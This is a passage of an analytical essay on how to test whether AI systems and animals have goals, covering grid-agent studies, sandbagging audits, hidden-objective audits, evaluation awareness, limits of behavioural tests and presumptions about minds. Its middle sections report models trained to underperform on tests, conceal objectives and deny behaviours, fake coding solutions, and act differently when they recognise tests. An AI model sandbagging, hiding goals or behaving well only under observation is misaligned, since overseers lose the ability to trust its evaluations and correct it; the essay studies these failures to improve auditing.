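When the way to the goal led through a locked door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suggest that it may have learned from its training text that keys help players progress in games. A score based only on reaching the goal square would count these detours simply as mistakes.

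Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the language model's map of the grid at each move from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It located the goal and the model's position to within two squares on average, but was less good at finding walls. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. An observer who compared the model's moves only with the real grid could have mistaken some of these errors for a lack of goal-directedness.

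The 58 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on an inaccurate map by luck. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better overall, with about 87 per cent optimal on it compared with 82.5 per cent on the reconstructed maps.

It is also unclear how the model uses the information that the second network found. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere, its choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Mini and colleagues had better evidence that their maze-solver used its record of the cheese, because they could often redirect it by changing that record.

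Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which fog hid most of the squares. GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen. The researchers wisely left these grids out of the main study, because they couldn't tell whether a low score reflected a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

### Is the measure in the eye of the beholder?

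Rajcic and Søgaard draw the more radical conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, as in the grid without cheese, acting at random is as good as any other policy. A stone that craves cheese can't move, so it can't do better or worse. And a mouse that wants to reach a black hole will end up in it whichever way it goes.

They say that without some qualification, the definition of goal-directedness makes every agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They accept that MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for the grid without cheese, but object that zero is also the highest score available there, so it shows only that all behaviours are equal, not that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, and a zero should not be taken as evidence that the goal is absent. But this is no reason to reject the measure, because the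 mouse's moves are no evidence either way, and a measure of evidence should then give zero.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole is a harder case, because a researcher could say that the mouse affects the outcome by choosing its route. But if the goal is only to end up in the black hole, the formula gives zero whether or not the mouse is described that way, because every route has the same value and the only model policy is random choice. The score can be above zero for a different goal that includes taking a particular route.

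Their stronger argument is about how much detail to include when describing a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, may want to eat it now or store it for later, or may only want to stop being hungry. Someone can always add another detail to the description. Suppose there is cheddar on one side of the grid and brie on the other. A mouse that always goes to the cheddar scores 0.69 for getting cheddar and zero for getting cheese, since it would get cheese either way.

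An experimenter can settle many of these questions one at a time, just as moving the food and devaluing it can distinguish other goals. For example, she could put cheese on only one side or feed the mouse first. She can't test every detail that someone might add, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment will yield one complete description of what the mouse wants. But she may still be able to find out whether it prefers cheddar to brie.

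They also consider two mice that can see each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and what the first expects it to do in turn. The calculations soon become too long to carry out. This is a serious practical problem for scoring AI systems that deal with people and with one another, but it doesn't show that there is no correct score.

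Rajcic and Søgaard also don't think that looking inside a system solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no unique signature inside a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. However, these networks only sorted points into classes, and raw weights are hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues found traces of a goal in a single network's activity as it ran, without assuming that other networks would look the same.

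Finally, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and so can't be an objective property of the system. The premise is true of all the scores described here. But a quantity that depends on a choice can still be objective once someone has made that choice. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to her seat. Both speeds are objective, and the zero doesn't imply that she is staying in one place. Similarly, the agent that follows the light scores 0.69 in a model that includes the light and zero in one that doesn't, and two researchers who use the same model will get the same score.

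Their conclusion does follow if an objective measure has to be independent of every choice the researcher makes. No score described here is objective in that sense. They also say they could accept such measures as useful tools, provided researchers state their assumptions openly and use the tools only where they are suitable. Their examples support only this more modest position.

### Reading a zero

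A score of zero is therefore relative to a list of goals and a model of the setting. If the researcher wants to draw conclusions about what the system is trying to do, she also needs to measure its abilities. Once she has stated all of these, a score of zero can be strong evidence.

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right 100 times and goes to the cheese exactly 50 times, so it scores zero. This result is about 6,000 times less likely if the mouse wants cheese enough to choose it 70 per cent of the time than if it doesn't care about cheese. An observer who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should now think there is less than a 0.02 per cent chance that the mouse wants cheese that much.

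She can be this confident only if she knows the mouse can smell the cheese. If it can't, recording more choices won't help, because they will all fail for the same reason to reveal any goal it has. If there was a light above the grid that she didn't record, the mouse's 50 left and 50 right turns may have followed it perfectly.

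## How a test can miss a language model's goals

A test can miss a goal that a language model has. The model may lack an ability the test requires, just as a mouse that wants cheese may fail to find it because it can't smell. The prompt may not bring out a tendency the model has, or the situation that would trigger the tendency may never come up. The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In each case, the result looks the same as if the model had no goal.

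### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's argument that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction.

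According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who study language models usually apply the distinction between performance and competence only to a model's successes. They ask whether a model that does well could have done so without the competence being tested, but they tend to conclude that a model that does badly lacks it. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this is an overreaction to the opposite mistake of reading human qualities into models.

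One of their examples comes from Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank. A researcher can ask a model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to answer 1 or 2. Or she can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that models often score higher with the second method. A model that fails the first test may therefore track grammar quite well but be bad at answering questions about it.

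A model may also need more computation than the test allows. One experimental model can process a sentence any number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars, "but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. In other cases, one process in a network disrupts another. Small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition still made mistakes for a while, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

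A model's failure can be blamed on a limitation other than the one being tested, but that explanation needs its own test. Some models that solved analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which language models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. Researchers can check this by giving the models that tool. If the models still failed, difficulty with counting would not explain the failure.

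A test can miss a goal when the subject doesn't know how to act on it, just as a test can miss an ability when the subject has no motive to use it. An animal that ignores a mark on its face when it looks in a mirror may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Similarly, a language model that does nothing to protect a file may want to protect it but not know how.

### Apple's impossible puzzles

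A 2025 dispute shows how hard it can be to say why a model failed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the researchers could make it harder by adding disks.

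The models' accuracy fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point they also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had room for much more. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that these models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three, but the researchers included such cases and counted them all as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later re-examination, makes the same criticism. The objection is decisive for those cases, because a test that no system could pass has a sensitivity of zero, and failing it is not evidence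 that a system lacks what the test is meant to detect.

Lawsen's objection to the Tower of Hanoi results is weaker. A tower of 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, the full list would be about five times as long as the 64,000 tokens most of the models could write. But he estimates that the models could write out the solution for 12 or 13 disks, and most of them failed on towers of fewer than nine. He suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and quotes one model's output that includes this explanation.

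He then asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He admits he ran too few trials for a strong statistical result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it shows that a model knows the method but not that it can carry the method out for hundreds of moves. Even a model that got 99.9 per cent of its tokens right would complete the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake only about 8 per cent of the time.

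A model that gives up at eight disks may be unable to go on, may misjudge how much room it has for its answer, or may be aiming for a short one. Its score is the same in all three cases. Everitt and colleagues suggested that models that measured a block only once were aiming for short answers. To find out whether a model was trying to solve the puzzle, a researcher would need to change both the answer format, as Lawsen did, and the length of the task.

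### Bringing a tendency out

Elicitation means trying to bring out what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers reword the prompt, give examples or train the model further. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied how well these methods work when someone has made elicitation difficult, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability by doing worse on a test than one could.

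One team prepared five language models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. The models could also have harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity to find out which ones were underperforming. It correctly identified one of the two underperforming models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three normal ones.

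In the next phase, the second team could also train the models. Training an underperforming model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The team ended with two correct classifications out of five. Because only one team did the detecting, the exercise can't show how often such audits succeed in general. But it does show that capable people can spend weeks on elicitation and still get a false null result.

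Training a model to reveal its goals is riskier than training it to reveal its abilities. Training it on one correct answer is unlikely to teach it a subject it doesn't know. But a researcher who trains a model to act as if it had a certain goal may give it that goal, in which case she has learned only that the model can acquire it.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the way its answers were scored, and not to reveal it. They then asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. Those teams could examine the model's weights and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

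This suggests that behaviour alone was not enough, but only one team had to rely on behaviour alone. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Training data can reveal a lot about what someone trained a model to do, so what the other teams saw inside the network may have contributed little to their success.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran audits on a much larger scale, using an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unusual behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. Some of the behaviours are closer to habits than to goals, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, while others are closer to goals, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or withholding information from users who might harm animals.

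The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, which used a second model to write many different texts for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58 per cent.

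Some behaviours are hard to find because they appear only in certain situations. One model gives only praise to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claims to work there will see nothing odd, however long the conversation. The agent rarely discovered this behaviour by conversation alone, but it found it in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another when it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies.

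The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of investigations for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. If an audit detected 22 per cent of hidden behaviours and never gave a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability of a hidden behaviour only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent. Even this overstates the value of a real audit, because nobody could check which of the ten guesses was right.

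The auditor in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours from narrow, deliberate training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. Nobody knows which of their groups a new model would most resemble, so a developer can't apply a detection rate from this study to her own audit.

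### When a model can recognise a test

A test could be a poor guide to how a language model normally behaves if the model can tell the test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Drivers create the same problem when they keep to the speed limit near police cars, because speeds recorded there don't show how people usually drive.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by showing them transcripts and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

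The wording of the questions mattered. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions and searched for the best combination of up to five for each model. Questions that worked very well for one model could do little better than chance for another. A researcher who used the same questions for every model would have underestimated some of them, and would not have known beforehand which ones.

Models that seem to recognise a test may partly be recognising a style of writing. Every model rated transcripts of real use by Claude models as more realistic than those by other models, and which model had produced a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the scores. Li and colleagues stress that they measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

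Models sometimes bring up being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

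There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes research in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. If a test finds no covert actions in such a case, that is partly because the model recognised the test. Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave badly in a simulation because it thinks nothing there has real consequences.

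More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet carry out in real life. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect it was being tested when given such a task, however realistic the setting.

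### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

Developers often search a model's answers for remarks about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such remarks with the internal activity of six models, using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for one distinction in that activity. At the best layer of every model, the probe separated test questions from real conversations clearly better than chance, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it thought it was being tested. The probe's reading for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its reply.

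The probes may have detected differences in topic and style between standard test questions and everyday chat, rather than awareness of a test. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's internal activity towards the test-like side, the model became more likely to say that it was being tested. This suggests that the probe had detected something connected to what the model says about tests, even if it was not quite a belief.

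*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, warns that a lack of remarks about being tested is no evidence that a model is unaware of the test. This is slightly too strong. If an aware model mentions the test 6 per cent of the time and an unaware one never does, one answer that doesn't mention it lowers the probability of awareness from 50 per cent to about 48.

Heidari and colleagues also report that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested. The evaluator was right to withhold judgement if it couldn't estimate how the model would have behaved without that suspicion. But it would probably have given a verdict on a model that had the same suspicion and didn't mention it.

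### What finite tests cannot identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that, under certain conditions, behavioural tests can't identify a model's underlying objective. He illustrates this with agents that must cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, guardrails surround the safe bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut to save steps. Both would pass every test, but they would behave differently in real layouts, half of which have no guardrails.

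The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible objectives include some that make behaviour depend on information connected with being tested.
- At least two possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in all the tested situations and to different behaviour elsewhere.

If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every tested situation, each possible set of test results is as likely under one as under the other. The results therefore cannot favour either objective, whatever rule is used to interpret them.

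The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that the two objectives differ only where nobody has looked. The same problem arises with a fridge light. Someone who wonders whether the light stays on when the door is shut will see it on every time she opens the door, whether or not it does. She still has good reason to think that it goes off, because she knows how people build fridges. Santos-Grueiro says that his theorem is not a universal impossibility result and doesn't make behavioural tests worthless. A null result can still support a denial if we have reason to think that the alternatives that fit it are improbable.

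She could also leave a camera in the fridge, which would film the light without opening the door. A test that a model can't distinguish from real use would do the same job. Santos-Grueiro gives a formula for how much this helps:

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R))

Here V is the largest possible difference between the model's probability of doing something in a test and its probability of doing it in real use. R is whether the situation is a test or real use, Z is what the model observes, and I(Z; R) is how much information, in nats, Z gives about R. If I(Z; R) is zero, the model must behave the same way in tests and in real use. If it is 0.005 nats, V is at most 0.1, so a model that never does something harmful in tests would do it at most 10 per cent of the time in real use.

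Current models seem to get much more information than that. A model that scores 0.89 on Li and colleagues' measure must get at least 0.14 nats from the transcripts. If it got as much while it was acting, the limit would be about 53 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring. But the formula gives only an upper limit, because a model may be able to tell tests from real use and still behave the same way in both.

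Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The experimenter must be able to design the agent's surroundings, and the agent must see everything relevant and pursue its goal perfectly, even in new surroundings. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. They also cite a 2025 proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues that an observer can learn less about an agent's goals when the agent's picture of the world is inaccurate or when conditions change.

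These proofs are compatible because Amin and Singh assume that the agent always does what best serves its goal. This assumption rules out both Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner and an agent that pursues its goal only when nobody is testing it. Whether a developer can infer a model's goals from its behaviour therefore depends on whether she has grounds for a similar assumption.

### Looking inside the model

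Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence from inside the model as well as from its behaviour. Such evidence could help with the fridge, because anyone who traced the wiring would see that the door operates a switch, but we understand the inside of a language model far less well than a fridge's wiring.

A researcher building a probe has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it, so a probe for evaluation awareness won't reveal a secret loyalty to a country. She also has to guess what form the information takes. When Arghal and colleagues looked for a map of the grid inside their model, a simple linear probe identified only 39 per cent of the squares in one set of grids, while a more flexible probe identified about 76 per cent. The same kind of map was also considerably harder to recover after the model had reasoned about its next move than before. Someone who had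 used only the linear probe, or had looked only after the reasoning, could have concluded that the model had hardly any map.

Probes also give false alarms. In Taylor and colleagues' game, probes for deception correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but harmless quirks in other models also triggered them. The team found the readings hard to interpret and didn't know how far to trust them.

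Some tools don't require the researcher to know what she is looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which people can then try to label. Sheshadri and colleagues had an auditing agent investigate a model that was biased against laws regulating AI. Using conversation alone, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 investigations. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8 of 16.

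But two of the tools that used only prompts did better still, succeeding in 15 of 16 investigations of the same model. Overall, the auditor did best with prompt-only tools, and no tool that used the model's internal activity matched them. One internal tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report faults they didn't have, and the auditor did worse with it than without it. In another case, the model was faking solutions to coding problems, and the autoencoder pointed to features about competitive programming. This was close to the right answer, but the auditor asked the model general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

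These results seem to conflict with Marks and his colleagues' experiment, in which only the team without access to the model's insides failed. The training data may explain the difference, since the successful teams could read it and Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor could not. Another possible explanation is that Marks's auditors were people, who may make better use of confusing internal evidence than a small AI model does.

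Internal evidence can be useful even when it is weaker than behavioural evidence, because it may fail for different reasons. If a goal appears only in a situation nobody has thought of, more conversation won't reveal it, but a trace of it in the network might suggest which situation to try. However, none of the internal tools helped the auditor find the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers.

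### What developers claim

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, so they can't withhold judgement for ever. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". Here Anthropic denies only that the model has goals that are dangerous, coherent and misaligned all at once. The model could still have goals that are harmless, incoherent or in line with what the developer wanted, and Anthropic accepts that it is misaligned to a limited extent in some situations.

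Anthropic supports its conclusion with three claims, which together are a sensible way to argue for a denial. The first gives a starting probability, based on experience with earlier models and what training rewards. The second is the null result of its alignment assessment. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and Anthropic discusses evaluation awareness and the realism of its tests to defend their sensitivity.

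The third claim rests partly on the model not being very reliable on complex tasks. This evidence is weaker if the model could have been underperforming. To rule that out, Anthropic would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's own test scores, such as its performance after further training that should have brought out its full ability.

*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum post about the same model, quotes Anthropic as having "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which is more cautious than the heading. The post calls the reasoning circular because Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems that measure its capabilities. This possibility weakens any evidence that passed through those systems, but it doesn't affect evidence the model couldn't have influenced. It also isn't evidence that the model has hidden goals.

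*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar criticism more carefully. A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. The critique argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning it doesn't write down, that Anthropic underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, and that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model they judge, so they may share its blind spots. It adds that these problems show some of the verdicts are too confident, but don't show that the model is unsafe.

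In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model does better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. It also reports that Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. The better scores may reflect a real improvement, a greater tendency to behave well in tests, or both. To find out, Anthropic could compare the two models on tasks that neither can distinguish from ordinary use.

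## Which way to presume when absence is not established

A developer who has tested a model for a goal and found no sign of it may still think the model might have it. Until she knows more, she has to presume one way or the other. Psychologists who study animals have traditionally presumed against the more sophisticated mental process. Spaemann presumes in favour of a silent patient on the basis of kinship, which a learned system lacks. A presumption about such a system therefore needs another basis, such as the simplicity of an explanation or the harm a mistake could do.

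### Morgan's canon

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that nobody may explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if a lower one could explain it. This rule became known as Morgan's canon. One of his examples was a dog that learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan thought the dog had lifted the latch by accident and learned to repeat the movement because it worked, though an admirer might have thought that it understood latches.

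Even in Morgan's explanation, the dog has a goal, since it repeated the movement to get out. His canon may therefore be a reason not to credit a language model with reasoning, but it isn't yet a reason to deny that the model has goals.

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick shows that people have used the rule in several ways. Some early behaviourists took it to forbid explaining any animal behaviour by mental states. Some researchers today conclude, at least provisionally, that the lower process is at work and the higher one is absent. Others refuse to accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower one, but don't accept the lower one either. Morgan himself wavered between denying the higher process and withholding judgment. In his book on Ockham's razor, Elliott Sober distinguishes a "razor of denial" from a "razor of silence". Velasco compares them to atheism and agnosticism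 in a review of the book.

Peter Carruthers argued that simpler processes could explain the experiments that seemed to show metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states, in animals, and inferred that animals lack it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism". He says a researcher can stay neutral if the results fit both explanations. Failing to see a sophisticated mind in an animal that has one is also an error, and a rule that always favours the lower explanation makes that error more likely, even though people may well be too quick to see such minds in animals.

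Defenders of the canon often reply that simpler explanations are better. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, blames an influential history of psychology for spreading the idea that Morgan meant this. But Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth", and thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour the same way as a person's.

Sober objects that there is more than one kind of simplicity, and that different kinds can favour different explanations. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees solve a problem in similar ways, and that humans do it by reasoning about causes. Crediting chimpanzees with the same reasoning gives them a more sophisticated process, but it may require only one evolutionary change, in an ancestor of both species, whereas a different process in chimpanzees would require two. Counting evolutionary changes can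 therefore favour the explanation with the more sophisticated process, so a preference for simplicity does not justify a general preference for denying such processes.

Sober's example depends on common ancestry, which language models don't share with us. They resemble people because they learned from text people wrote. His objection still applies, because anyone who argues from simplicity has to say which kind of simplicity they mean. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs also suggest that simplicity is little help in deciding whether an agent wants something or nothing.

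*Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) argues that Morgan had a better argument than philosophers usually allow. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty also has the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces some useful behaviour, that behaviour does not explain why the higher one would have evolved. The paper does not aim to defend the canon itself. Morgan's assumptions also fit language models badly. A model may write a correct program for a puzzle but fail to carry out the steps, so there is no agreed ranking of faculties on which to place it.

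A more promising defence of the canon is that simple processes are common in nature and so more probable beforehand. Fitzpatrick accepts this where there is evidence for it. Metacognition, for example, is probably too demanding for the tiny brain of a fruit fly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) entry on Morgan's canon similarly suggests using it only where researchers have good evidence that a species has the simpler capacity. But then the evidence about the species justifies the presumption, and a researcher can include it in her initial probability without any special rule. Nobody has comparable figures for how many learned systems have goals.

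Presuming against minds can also lead researchers to set the standard too high. Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. Researchers could judge a learned system the same way on the Tower of Hanoi. Few people could write out the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake, and nobody would conclude from a mistake that the person wasn't trying to solve the puzzle.

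### Presuming that animals are conscious

Kristin Andrews, who described the gaming problem with Jonathan Birch, proposes the opposite presumption. In her 2024 article *All Animals Are Conscious*, she recommends that scientists start by assuming that every animal is conscious. Her proposal does not mention goals.

Scientists usually decide which animals are conscious by looking for markers, such as nursing a wound. Andrews, in *New paper in Mind & Language*, points out that this method can lead to the conclusion that *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 nerve cells, is conscious. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can drop the markers that the worm satisfies or stop using markers altogether. Andrews prefers to stop using them, because she thinks nobody can say which animals are conscious without a secure theory of consciousness. According to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals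 Are Conscious?*, she also finds serious problems in the existing theories, so they can't settle the matter either.

Andrews argues that assuming all animals are conscious would help scientists develop a better theory of consciousness, because they would ask how animals are conscious instead of which ones are. The assumption is open to revision, since she says in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

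Part of this reasoning carries over to goals. A researcher who assumes an agent is pursuing something will ask what, and may try moving the coin or opening a door in the maze. If she assumes it pursues nothing, she may never think of these experiments. Like Andrews's assumption, this one is a way of organising research, and she can adopt it without believing the agent probably has a goal.

But Andrews's main reason for changing the default is weaker for goals than for consciousness. Experimenters don't need a theory of consciousness to find out whether a rat presses a lever for food, because they can make the food unpleasant and see whether the rat presses less. The assumption that every learned system has a goal would also be impossible to refute unless researchers first specified which goals they meant, because some goal fits any behaviour.

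### The cost of each mistake

Withholding judgement doesn't settle what to do. An engineer who can't say whether the controller of a chemical plant has a goal that conflicts with its operators' instructions still has to decide whether to leave it running. She could act as if the controller has no such goal when it does (a false denial), or as if it has one when it doesn't (a false attribution).

Let p be the probability that it has the goal, D the cost of a false denial and A the cost of a false attribution. Acting on the denial costs p × D on average, while acting as if the goal were there costs (1 − p) × A. Acting on the denial is therefore the cheaper choice only if

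p < A / (A + D)

If a false denial would be nine times as bad as a false attribution, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. In the earlier example of the agent that might want food, the probability that it did was 16.7 per cent after one null result and 0.8 per cent after three independent ones. The observer should therefore not act on a denial after one null result, but may do so after three. If the same fault could have caused all three, the probability is still 16.7 per cent and she should not act on a denial.

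Evidence can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose these are the probabilities that the plant's controller has a conflicting goal, and the engineer is considering several uses for the controller. The table's figures for how bad each error would be are invented, and a false attribution always counts as 1.

| Use | Cost of a false denial | Threshold | Act on the denial at 16.7%? | Act on the denial at 0.8%? |
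|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a simulated plant | 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Run the real plant with an operator watching | 9 | 10% | No | Yes |
| Run the real plant unsupervised | 999 | 0.1% | No | No |

At a probability of 0.8 per cent, the engineer can consistently let the controller run the plant while someone watches but refuse to let it run unattended, without changing her mind about its goals. Likewise, two people who disagree about whether tests have "shown" that a system has no dangerous goals may agree on the probability that it has them but disagree about how much harm they could do.

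### Precaution towards possible minds

The threshold rule compares only two actions, and an action in between often has a lower expected loss. Suppose a false denial brings a loss of 9, a false attribution brings a loss of 1, and the probability of a goal is 5 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.45 from acting on the denial and 0.95 from acting as if the goal were there. A precaution that adds a loss of 0.1 but prevents two-thirds of the loss from a false denial has an expected loss of 0.1 plus 5 per cent of 3, or 0.25. It is therefore the best choice, even though 5 per cent is below the threshold.

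Birch developed an approach of this kind for sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure, in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. He calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and people know enough about it to design precautions. Anyone whose decisions put such a being at risk should consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk. Birch thinks panels of ordinary citizens should help judge this, since it depends on values as well as science.

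British law already follows this approach to some extent. In 2021 Birch led a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and the government then extended a bill on animal sentience to cover them without waiting for proof. Birch (2025) writes in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* that scientists find the idea of consciousness in all vertebrates and many invertebrates less controversial than they once did.

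Requiring a realistic possibility also helps avoid precautions for stones. If someone thought a false denial a million times as bad as a false attribution, her threshold for taking precautions would be a probability of about one in a million. Hardly anyone could trust an estimate that small, so she might feel obliged to take precautions for stones. Birch avoids this by asking for evidence about the being before anyone weighs the two errors. A strict follower of the threshold rule could call his cut-off arbitrary, but it is sensible as long as people can't distinguish one tiny probability from another.

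Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight colleagues, including Birch and Chalmers, applied similar reasoning to AI in their 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future, and that either property might be enough to make a system matter morally. A robustly agentic system pursues goals using something like beliefs, desires and reflection on them. They ask AI companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. They don't claim that current systems are conscious.

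In a 2023 paper, Sebo and Long proposed giving some moral consideration to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. Under the threshold rule, that would make sense if a false denial were 999 times as bad as a false attribution. This sounds extreme, but giving some consideration can mean losing very little if the being turns out not to be conscious. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, and described this as a low-cost measure in case the models have welfare.

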